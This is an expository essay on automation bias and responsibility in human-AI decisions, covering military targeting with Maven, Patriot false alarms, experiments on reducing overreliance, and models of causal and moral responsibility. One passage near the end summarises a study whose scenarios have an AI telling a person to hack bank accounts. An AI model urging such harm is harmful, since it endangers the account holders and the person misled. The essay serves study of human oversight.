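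The board counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missiles that Patriot batteries engaged. Suppose the system mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile and recognises every real missile. It would give 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so an operator who fired at every alarm would be wrong 82% of the time. With one mistake in 10,000 flights, it would still give about four false alarms and nine true ones. These error rates are invented, and the calculation includes many flights that never came near a Patriot battery. An operator told only that the system is 99.9% accurate would not know that most of its alarms could be false.

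The design was automatic because a ballistic missile leaves no time for discussion, and an operator who hesitates over a real one may lose everyone the battery protects. Narrower criteria and a longer wait would have made the Tornado safer, but in a war with hundreds of incoming missiles they might have led to more deaths than they prevented. The right setting depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the air, which neither the designers nor the crew could know in advance.

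### Maven in the war with Iran

During the US war with Iran in 2026, the argument centred on Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision aid that brings intelligence from many sources into one system. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, Maven ran on Anthropic's language model Claude and helped to generate and prioritise targets. Lyngaas's CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites several people familiar with US operations, who said that AI tools including Claude had flagged potential targets for commanders.

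Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told a Senate committee the Pentagon's position: "We follow the law and humans make decisions." An official added that responsibility lies with the human operator and the chain of command. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define "appropriate".

Hegseth's statement can be true even if the software determines which targets a person ever sees, a problem that War on the Rocks calls the "triage trap". The captain in the diversion could find the missing airports on a chart, but a commander looking at targets drawn from hundreds of thousands of data points has no comparable way to find the ones the software left out.

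Some considerations are also hard to rank. The commentary describes a hypothetical enemy commander who could lawfully be struck but is in secret talks about a ceasefire. A program could rank him first for military value. But whether killing him is worth ending the talks depends on what the war is for, and any weight the software gave to the talks would be somebody's political judgment expressed as a number.

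### How fast is too fast

The argument for speed is that targets move and the enemy is making decisions too, so a side that takes an hour to act on information may be acting on a situation that no longer exists. The retired general Michael Kurilla, who oversaw the US bombing of Iran in 2025, said that the speed at which people could gather and analyse data had once limited operations in Afghanistan. In Lyngaas's report, Kurilla credits AI with bringing the data to commanders in a more coherent form. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had replaced work people did by hand in eight or nine separate systems.

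A person copying information between nine systems can make errors at each step and has less attention left for the decision, so removing that work helps prevent mistakes. Speed can also protect people, as it did when Patriot batteries engaged incoming missiles.

Faster analysis moves the delay to the people who approve the results. Kurilla said that his command had built a system that could handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, and that his successor was using it against Iran. War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes a day would leave roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision.

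A thousand strikes a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but that would be the time available for each decision only if one person made them all without a break. If 30 people were on duty at all times and each strike needed one of them, each decision could take about 43 minutes. If three of them had to review every proposal and they rejected half, the time would fall to about seven minutes. This rate is therefore compatible with careful review or with almost none. To tell which it was, an investigator would need to know the number of reviewers and proposals and the time people spent on each proposal.

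Slower decisions can also be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when he led a US Army Ranger platoon. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between reports might have changed the outcome. However, he objects to letting a machine make the decision, arguing that close ground combat is too chaotic and deceptive for it.

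His account suggests that asking for confirmation, the usual remedy, may not be enough. Three sources agreed, but people who have just heard that the enemy is near may be more likely to think they see one. A system that combines many sources could create the same false confidence on a larger scale if several of its inputs come from one mistaken report and the screen shows them as separate confirmations.

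### The school strike and the question of control

In February 2026, a US strike hit an elementary school in Iran, killing at least 168 children, according to Iranian state media. Some Democrats in Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI was partly at fault. Lyngaas reported in May that the Pentagon was investigating and that it was not yet clear whether AI had played any role in the error. This evidence doesn't show whether a commander followed a bad machine recommendation.

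If the school was on a list of proposed targets, investigators would have to examine the final approval and also find out which data put the school on the list, what the reviewers saw, and whether anything on their screens would have shown that it was a school. War on the Rocks points to the US review of a mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. Investigators can't do the same if a system leaves no usable record of how it chose a target.

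*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Their point about approval is sound and fits the experiments. The students who ordered the wrong repair in the life-support simulation had confirmed the diagnosis, and the Patriot crew had decided to fire. The witnesses' warning is not a measurement, however, and does not establish that commanders approved anything carelessly.

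A high approval rate wouldn't show whether reviewers were catching wrong targets, just as it doesn't show whether doctors who usually accept a program's first diagnosis are catching its mistakes. To find out, an investigator would have to re-examine a sample of the proposed targets with more time and better information, identify the wrong ones, and count how many of those the reviewers had stopped.

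## Display and procedure changes that reduce overreliance

People who approve a wrong recommendation often had the information they needed to reject it. Designers have tried to prevent this by changing when the advice appears, what appears beside it, and what people must do before they can accept it. Employers can also use instructions and training. But any measure that makes people doubt wrong advice may also make them doubt right advice, which is usually far more common.

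### Comparing the pair with the better party alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In nearly all of them, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper compares results across tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of individual results.

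People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But on average they did worse than whichever party was better alone.

| Results included | Pair compared with the better party alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | 0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| People better than the AI | 0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

These averages don't show what share of human-AI pairs did better than the better of the two alone. Results varied greatly between experiments and depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which people did different tasks using the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy.

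| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. People who knew birds could choose when to follow its advice, but people who could barely recognise a fake review had little basis for rejecting the AI's advice.

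The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents search for papers and extract the results. The analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that included the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each step, so the agents may have made errors that nobody noticed.

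People working with a recommender can still be more accurate than either alone. In an experiment at IBM on business decisions, people alone were right 72% of the time, a recommender 75%, and people with the recommender 76% (Baudel, Verbockhaven and colleagues, *ObjectivAIze*, 2021; first published as *Addressing Cognitive Biases in Augmented Business Decision Systems*, 2020). People and the recommender were about equally accurate on their own, which is also when a pair gains in the model of two noisy rankings described earlier. But the pair got just one more decision in 100 right than the recommender did, and a company would have to pay someone to review all 100. When the recommender was wrong, it lowered the quality of people's decisions by 5%.

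### Thinking before seeing the advice

People who have already formed a view can compare the advice with it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to encourage this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. The 199 online participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested four ranked substitutes, with figures for each. In a quarter of cases, it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient because it failed to recognise the one with the most carbohydrate.

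In one version, participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice and could then change it. In another, they had to press a button to see the advice. In a third, they had to wait 30 seconds and were told on screen that the AI was processing the image. Two other versions showed the advice and its explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain.

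| Measure | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Wanted to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

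The forcing steps more than tripled people's success when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better in those cases. The three methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which is best.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have lost some right answers when the advice was right. The averages imply that accuracy in those cases was about 72% if the advice appeared immediately and 67% after a forcing step. By those figures, forcing would raise overall accuracy only if the advice was wrong in more than about one case in five. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded averages, but it is a reason not to force people to think about every recommendation from a very good system. Forcing could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

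People found the forcing versions significantly more complex. They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less willing to use them, but those differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the people who trusted and liked their version most tended to do worst. A company that chooses a design by asking staff which they prefer could easily pick the one that lets the most errors through.

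Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Both halves got better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But only the half that enjoyed thinking more got significantly better at the whole task, which also required choosing the best substitute. Their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rose from 3% to 6%. The half that enjoyed thinking more was also the one that liked the forcing versions less.

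People who answer before seeing the AI's suggestion can still abandon a right answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated tumour cells this way. When they changed their judgement to agree with the AI, they corrected 29 wrong judgements and abandoned 38 right ones. Everyone answered first, so it's unclear whether they would have abandoned more right judgements if they had seen the AI's suggestion first.

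A short deadline may weaken the method further. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for trauma teams, reviews experiments with non-experts. With more time, people moved away from wrong advice more often when the advice came first, and towards the advice more often when they gave their own answer first. People in a hurry apparently stay with whichever answer comes first. In another of these experiments, people under time pressure answered faster when the advice came first, and with similar accuracy.

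Baudel and colleagues compared five ways of presenting the recommendation and found that people resisted wrong ones more when they could choose whether to see the recommendation. But people who don't ask for it also miss correct recommendations, and the IBM recommender was right three times out of four.

### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed a larger change in 2023. In his "evaluative AI", the system presents competing hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, as Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*. The system doesn't recommend anything. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach, which Miller calls "recommend and defend".

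For the diversion, the screen might show A, B and C in no particular order. Under A, it would list the short flight as a point in favour and the tight runway as a point against, and the captain would have to weigh them. Miller's proposal includes highlighting the most likely options, so the system would still narrow the choice, and an airport missing from the screen would be as hard to notice as before.

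Tests so far have had conflicting results. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) describes an experiment by Le and colleagues in which people judged whether house prices were low, medium or high. They made better decisions with evidence alone than with recommendations, and took no longer. In a separate experiment, Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The score in the table is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the stranger earned more than the median, 0 if not), so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.250.

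| Help | Average score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The version closest to Miller's proposal, which showed evidence only on request, had the worst average score. The differences in score were not statistically significant, but the extra time was. Only 63% of the people who had to ask for the evidence opened all of it in every case. The task was also a poor fit for the idea, because Miller had in mind important, infrequent decisions by people who know the field.

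In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for effects that measuring accuracy alone would miss. Their 290 participants judged whether a theme connected some of the words in a set of 16, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than people who received only a recommendation, though they took 48.5 seconds per decision instead of 28.9.

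Participants who saw recommendations required less evidence before they said yes than people who had no AI. Suppose two doctors each judge 100 skin lesions and each make 20 errors. One misses 15 cancers and raises five false alarms, while the other misses five and raises 15. They are equally accurate, but the second doctor needs less evidence to call a lesion cancer. Participants shown evidence without a recommendation did not shift significantly in that direction, though their estimated shift was about half as large as with a plain recommendation.

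The shift that Benk and Miller call a hidden bias isn't always harmful. Their participants started out strict, so lowering their threshold also made them miss fewer real themes. A lower threshold might be an improvement in cancer screening, but in a search for a suspect it could put an innocent person under investigation. The finding is most useful as a reason to count misses and false alarms separately whenever a display changes.

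People in urgent jobs may not want evidence alone. One emergency physician interviewed by the trauma researchers complained that a "medium" risk rating did not answer the main question: "is it recommended, or is it not?" Others wanted to be sure they could ignore a recommendation they thought was wrong.

### Explaining the recommendation

People may not read an explanation closely enough to find the flaw in a wrong recommendation, though that is its purpose. Buçinca and colleagues point out that people can also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the evidence people required dropped most when the recommendation came with an explanation.

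The two meta-analyses differ on whether explanations help. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, AI improved people's results more when its output came with explanations. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory.

The content of an explanation probably matters more than its presence. In the meal experiment, the carbohydrate and flavour figures described the substitutes, but the AI's error was in recognising the food on the plate, so a person could read every figure and still miss it. In the military experiment with plans A and B, reasons and uncertainties helped people reject far more bad plans. Participants could check the agent's reasons against information it had not taken into account.

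If the diversion software displayed "Runway data last updated at noon", the captain might check the evening's notices and discover the closed runway. A sentence explaining that A is closest would not reveal the closure.

### Warnings, responsibility and practice with failures

Instructions are very easy to add. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of instruction on 93 people, mostly students, who each chose five of ten applicants for two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants. For each job, it overrated two who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants had to open the applicants' profiles to find these errors.

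One group received only basic information about the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check. A third group read that data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

| Instruction | Detailed profile pages opened, first job | Correct choices out of 5, first job | Correct choices out of 5, second job |
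|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The warning significantly increased checking, but neither instruction significantly changed the number of correct choices. The warned group nevertheless rated its own decisions more highly than the basic group did. Kupfer and colleagues recommend warnings to improve decisions, which goes beyond their results. People who checked more generally chose better, but this may be because careful people do both. Every group also scored above four out of five, which left little room for improvement.

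The experiment also varied how much the dashboard condensed the data. Half of the participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, and the others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. For the first job, people who saw the single percentage spent 106 seconds on the overview page, compared with 181 seconds for the others, but they did not check the profiles measurably less or make worse choices.

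Telling people they are responsible has worked better elsewhere. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The results may differ because people in any experiment expect to be evaluated, so an extra sentence about responsibility may add little. Kupfer and colleagues also cite research in which people performed better when they had to answer for how they decided, but not for the result.

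A clinic could ask doctors to record one finding that they compared with the program's diagnosis. But a doctor who has nine seconds per option doesn't get more time to check by being responsible for the final choice.

Letting people experience a failure seems to reduce overreliance more than warning them of one. In the life-support simulation, people checked more after an early wrong diagnosis, and Kupfer and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Bahner and colleagues in which people also checked more after encountering errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system as a possible remedy for automation bias.

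Choosing how many errors to plant is difficult. Suppose a doctor sees 30 patients a day and the program is wrong for one in 100. The doctor will meet a real error about once every three working days. If the clinic plants one false diagnosis a day, the doctor will see errors more than four times as often as the program makes them, and may start rejecting correct diagnoses. The clinic must also reveal every planted error before it affects a patient. Planting errors only in training sessions avoids the risk to patients, but the doctor may behave differently there.

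### Professional oversight and second opinions

As a simpler safeguard, many organisations rely on a professional to review each recommendation. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The researchers measured effort and trustworthiness in about 500 people in a laboratory, then trained two systems on the data. They optimised one for accuracy, and it favoured men and Germans. They built the other to be fair across gender and nationality. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to, some with recommendations from one of these systems.

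Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias, but their own biases still affected the results. In interviews, they generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

A reviewer who looks at one case at a time is unlikely to notice this kind of error. If software recommends the man in 60 of 100 pairs of equally good applicants, none of those 60 recommendations looks wrong by itself. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore propose monitoring outcomes across many decisions, giving reviewers data on their own choices, and letting them record why they override the software. Their experiment did not test these measures.

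A second reviewer helps only if their mistakes can differ from the first reviewer's. In Skitka's flight simulation, pairs of students who shared an automated aid did no better than individuals. A clinic could instead have the second doctor diagnose the patient without seeing the program's list or the first doctor's choice.

Suppose the first doctor uses the program and is right for 97 patients in 100, while the second works alone and is right for 80, with unrelated errors. The second doctor will correctly disagree with the first in about two cases and wrongly disagree in about 19. If their discussions fix both errors but overturn three of the 19 correct diagnoses, the second opinion has made the results worse, and the clinic has paid for 100 extra readings. A second opinion makes more sense when the first doctor is wrong more often, or when the second has information that neither the first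 doctor nor the program has.

### Seconds, minutes and days

When people have only seconds to decide, remedies for overreliance have to come before the decision begins. The Patriot crew had about a minute, so a 30-second wait would have used half of it, and weighing evidence for and against would have taken more. Practice with false alarms could have taught the crew to recognize one without using any of that minute. Pilots can also receive information during normal flight so that they already have an airport in mind when something fails. Where one kind of error is clearly worse than any other, designers may prefer to restrict the choice.

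When people have minutes to decide, asking for their own answer first is a sensible default. The captain could enter one airport before the list appears, which takes little time and gives the first officer something to question. The delay is harder to justify in fast, repetitive work. At 60 cases an hour, a 30-second wait on every case adds half an hour to each hour of work. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using such steps only where they are likely to improve the decision substantially. If the wait applied to only six of the 60 cases, it would add three minutes. But the software has to identify those six, and its confidence scores may be high in exactly the cases it gets wrong.

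When a decision can take days, people can compare the evidence on every option and have someone else assess it independently. They can also ask for information the system didn't have. A company that hires over several weeks could have recruiters rank the applicants before they open the software's list, then have them discuss the largest differences. After a few hundred decisions, the company could check whether the software and the recruiters favoured the same groups.

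The evidence for these slower methods is the weakest, because the experiments gave people minutes at most for each decision. Many also used people recruited online, who had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others, all of which had tested experts on tasks from their own work. Doctors and pilots have followed wrong advice in other experiments, so expertise does not always prevent automation bias. A 30-second wait helped people choose ingredients, but a hospital should test it on its own doctors before adopting it, with some wrong diagnoses among the right ones.

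## How much responsibility the human choice carries

Organisations often leave the final choice to a person so that somebody is responsible for it. But "responsible" has several senses, and a person can be responsible in one but not another.

Take the earlier case in which the captain follows the list to airport A and overlooks a notice that half the runway is closed. The notice is in the briefing papers but not in the software's database. Suppose the aircraft runs off the end of the shortened runway and several passengers are hurt.

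Causal responsibility concerns what produced the accident. The captain's choice was one cause, because the aircraft would have stopped safely at B. The gap in the database was another, and so were the standard weights, since swapping two of them would have put B first. Role responsibility means the duties attached to a job. The captain's duties include reading the notices, and the database supplier's may include adding them to the database. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what people knew and could have done. Legal liability concerns who must pay or face punishment. The airline might have to compensate the passengers even if none of its staff did anything wrong.

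If the notice had never reached the aircraft, the captain's choice would still have helped cause the accident, but the captain would not have neglected a duty or deserved blame. A captain who ignored the notices but happened to choose B would have neglected a duty even though no accident occurred.

### Measuring a person's share of the outcome

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure a person's causal responsibility, based on how well an observer who knows the system's output could predict the final action. The person's share is zero if the output always determines the action, and 100% if the output doesn't help predict the action at all.

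They measure uncertainty with Shannon's entropy, *H*, which is the sum of −*p* × log₂ *p* over all the possible outcomes, where *p* is the probability of each. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and *n* equally likely outcomes have log₂ *n* bits. The person's share is

share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

where *Z* is the action taken and *Y* is everything the system contributed. The bottom of the fraction is the total uncertainty about the action, and the top is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known.

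Suppose a program advises a doctor to treat half of all patients and not to treat the other half, and the doctor agrees with 95% of each kind of advice. Before anyone sees the advice, the uncertainty about the doctor's choice is 1 bit. Afterwards it is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.286 bits, so the doctor's share of the responsibility is about 29%. If the doctor agreed only 70% of the time, the share would be about 88%.

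Now suppose that flights divert to ten airports equally often, and that the software cuts the ten to three for each flight. If the captain ignores the ranking and chooses each of the three equally often, the captain's share is log₂ 3 / log₂ 10 = 1.585 / 3.322, or about 48%. The cut alone has removed more than half of the uncertainty. If the captain takes the top airport 95% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, the share falls to about 10%.

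Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to an operator who has separate information. In their main example, the operator's share of the responsibility falls below 20% when the weapon is more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, and is close to zero when the weapon is more than three times as good. The share is higher if the designers and the operator disagree about which errors are worse, because the operator then has more reason to overrule the weapon.

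The model leaves out time, so it can assign a captain the same share of responsibility whether the aircraft waits for approval before turning or turns unless the captain cancels. This assumes that the captain would make the same choices in both cases, but a busy captain might not.

### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on students who played quality inspectors. Each student saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a group of mostly shorter rectangles (sound items) or mostly longer ones (defective items). A red or green square showed a system's verdict.

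The first experiment had 60 students. For half of them, the two groups of rectangles overlapped a lot, which made the task hard. Every student used both a weak system, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87% of the time. The predicted share in the table assumes a perfectly rational person who knows how good the system is.

| Task | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
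|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The prediction was least accurate for students with the hard task and the strong system, who overestimated their own ability and overruled the system too often. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the coloured square, so their larger share in determining the outcome made the results worse.

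A second experiment with 30 other students repeated this combination and found a share of 43%, again far above 12%. The same students also used a strong system set to catch nearly every defect, which meant it also rejected 65% of the sound items. Their share rose to 85%, while the predicted share was 73%. By moving a threshold, a designer can therefore greatly change how much people contribute without making the system any better at telling good items from bad.

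Across the six conditions in the two experiments, how much the students felt they had contributed closely matched their measured share, with a correlation of 0.94, though this is based on only six averages. But their feeling of having contributed depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed.

Most of the questions were about contribution, but one was about whether a human using the system "remains responsible" for the process. Students with the hard task and the strong system rated their own contribution 2.5 out of 7, yet their average answer on responsibility was 4.3. The scores come from different questions and are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that people don't think contributing little makes someone hardly responsible.

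### Why the share is not a measure of blame

Suppose two doctors each agree with a program about all 100 of their patients. One examined every patient and found the program right each time, while the other examined none. Both have a zero share of the responsibility. A doctor who decides by tossing a coin has a share of 100%, because nobody could predict the decisions from the program's advice. The formula measures how far the choices depart from the system's output and can't distinguish careful judgment from carelessness or chance.

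The share is also an average over many decisions, while an investigator usually has to judge a single decision. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) begins with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive and two other managers resigned. Whether they should have resigned depends partly on how many such warnings were false, and anti-fraud systems produce many false warnings.

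For single events, Douer and Meyer estimate how much of the information behind a decision came from the person, and separately how reasonable the decision was. In their example, a system raises an alarm about a condition that is present in 20% of cases. The chance that the condition is present is 72% given the alarm alone, 1% given the person's own observation alone, and 8% given both. The person ignores the alarm, and the condition turns out to be present.

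By their calculation, the person supplied 79% of the information and the decision was entirely reasonable, although it was wrong. Whether it was reasonable depends on how bad a miss is, which somebody has to decide first. They assume that a correct decision gains 10 points, a false alarm loses 10 and a miss loses 20. If a miss lost more than 220 points, ignoring the alarm would have been the worse choice even with only an 8% chance that the alarm was correct.

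Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that existing methods tend to put too much blame on whoever contributed most to an outcome. Their own method compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and takes into account what each party could be expected to know. In the diversion, this means asking whether a captain who had read the briefing papers would have avoided A, and whether a supplier who knew about the notices would have added them. If the answer to each question is yes, the captain and the supplier may both deserve blame, however much each contributed to the outcome.

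### Whether a machine can leave nobody responsible

Some philosophers think that nobody may be morally responsible for certain harms. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that we traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, but that this would be unjust for a machine that learns, because nobody can in principle predict its future behaviour. He considers it unrealistic to give up such machines, which leaves a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

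Robert Sparrow (2007) made a related argument about weapons that choose their own targets. In his view, a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths. He argued that the programmers did not choose the target, the commander did not control the weapon's choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

The diversion software doesn't fit Matthias's description because it adds up ratings with fixed weights, and an engineer could have predicted that it would recommend A whatever notices were missing from the database. Responsibility is hard to assign here because several people contributed to the accident and each can blame the others. The philosopher Kiener calls this surplus of candidates "responsibility abundance". The rash program comes closer to a responsibility gap, since it learned from photographs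 and neither its maker nor the doctor can tell in advance which new ones it will misread.

One reply is that the gap is an illusion. Suppose the maker of the rash program tested it thoroughly and reported its error rate honestly, but the program misses a lymphoma that no doctor could have recognised. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the same is true when a well-run laboratory test gives a false result. We call that bad luck, and a clinic can still assign someone to explain the error to the patient and correct it. This reply is convincing when someone has measured the risk. It is weaker if the clinic bought a new camera and nobody checked whether the program still worked, though the clinic is then an obvious candidate for blame because it failed to check.

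Another reply is that designers and commanders fill the responsibility gap, because they choose to build or use a system that they know will sometimes fail. This reply works well for the shortlist. If a designer restricts doctors to lists with 90% coverage, one patient in ten will get a wrong diagnosis however careful the doctor is. The designer can answer for that policy without predicting which patients will be misdiagnosed. A hospital manager or commander who approves the system can answer for it too, if they knew the error rate or should have asked about it.

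However, the designer of the diversion software isn't responsible for a captain's failure to read a runway notice the captain had. Sparrow's objection is also weaker for a shortlist than for an autonomous weapon, because a person did choose. It becomes stronger again as the person's share in the choice approaches zero. Douer and Meyer recall an example in which an operator alone in a room presses a button to authorise an attack every time a light comes on. No weapon fires without the operator's approval, but the operator knows nothing that could justify withholding it. If anyone is responsible for those attacks, it is mainly the people who designed the arrangement or ordered its use.

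### Control without constant intervention

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to prevent responsibility gaps by specifying what kind of control makes a person responsible. They build on a theory of free will in which people control their actions if those actions respond to reasons.

Their account has two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Tracing requires that its actions lead back to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

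The diversion software fails both the tracking and tracing conditions. It fails tracking because a captain whose aircraft has weak brakes has good reason to put runway length first but can't change the weights, and because the list stays the same when half of A's runway closes. Tracing fails if the engineer knows how the software works but not how crews use it, while the captain knows the situation but not what the software leaves out. A control for the weights and a live feed of runway notices would improve tracking, and training the captain in the software's limits would improve tracing.

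The tracking account and Douer and Meyer's measure can disagree. Suppose the captain sets the weights before departure, understands the database, and then always accepts the first airport. If those settings count as part of the system, the captain's share of causal responsibility is zero, even though the software closely follows the captain's reasons. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking doesn't rest only or mainly on a causal link between person and system. Douer and Meyer instead assume that control is meaningful only if the person has some causal responsibility. Tracking seems the better guide for a captain who has set up the software well, while Douer and Meyer's measure is better at identifying an operator who only presses a button.

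Tracking does not specify whose reasons the software should follow. An airline may want a cheap diversion while the captain wants a long runway, and software that perfectly follows the airline's reasons will then fail to follow the captain's. The theory can describe this conflict, but someone still has to decide whose reasons take priority.

### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

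Whether the captain is a moral crumple zone depends on the notice. If it never reached the aircraft and the press still blames "pilot error", the captain is one. If it was in the briefing papers and the captain had time to read them, some of the blame is fair. Elish's cases show that misplaced blame happens, but not how often. The British inquiry into the Patriot shooting, for example, looked beyond the crew to the system's criteria, the training and the missing communications equipment.

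Experiments give some idea of how people assign blame when the facts are unclear. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants. The studies described a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, without indicating who was at fault. One member was always human, and the other was either another person or an AI system.

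On a 100-point scale, participants put 7 to 14 points more responsibility on the human when the teammate was an AI. They did this even when they imagined being that human, apparently because they saw the AI as having less freedom to decide. The studies were not preregistered, and people might defend themselves harder in a disciplinary hearing than when imagining an error.

A machine's instruction may not protect people from blame either. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes scenarios in which an AI told a person to make money. In one, it told the person to hack bank accounts, and in another, the hacking was the person's own idea. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause, and more to blame, than the AI. But hacking bank accounts is obviously wrong, whereas a doctor who follows an incorrect diagnosis may have no way to tell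 that it is incorrect.

In a 2025 experiment published in NEJM AI, Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 US adults to act as jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants saw the radiologist as more culpable if an AI system had found the abnormality. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a post by AZmed, which sells such software, reports that 72.9% of participants judged against the radiologist in that situation.

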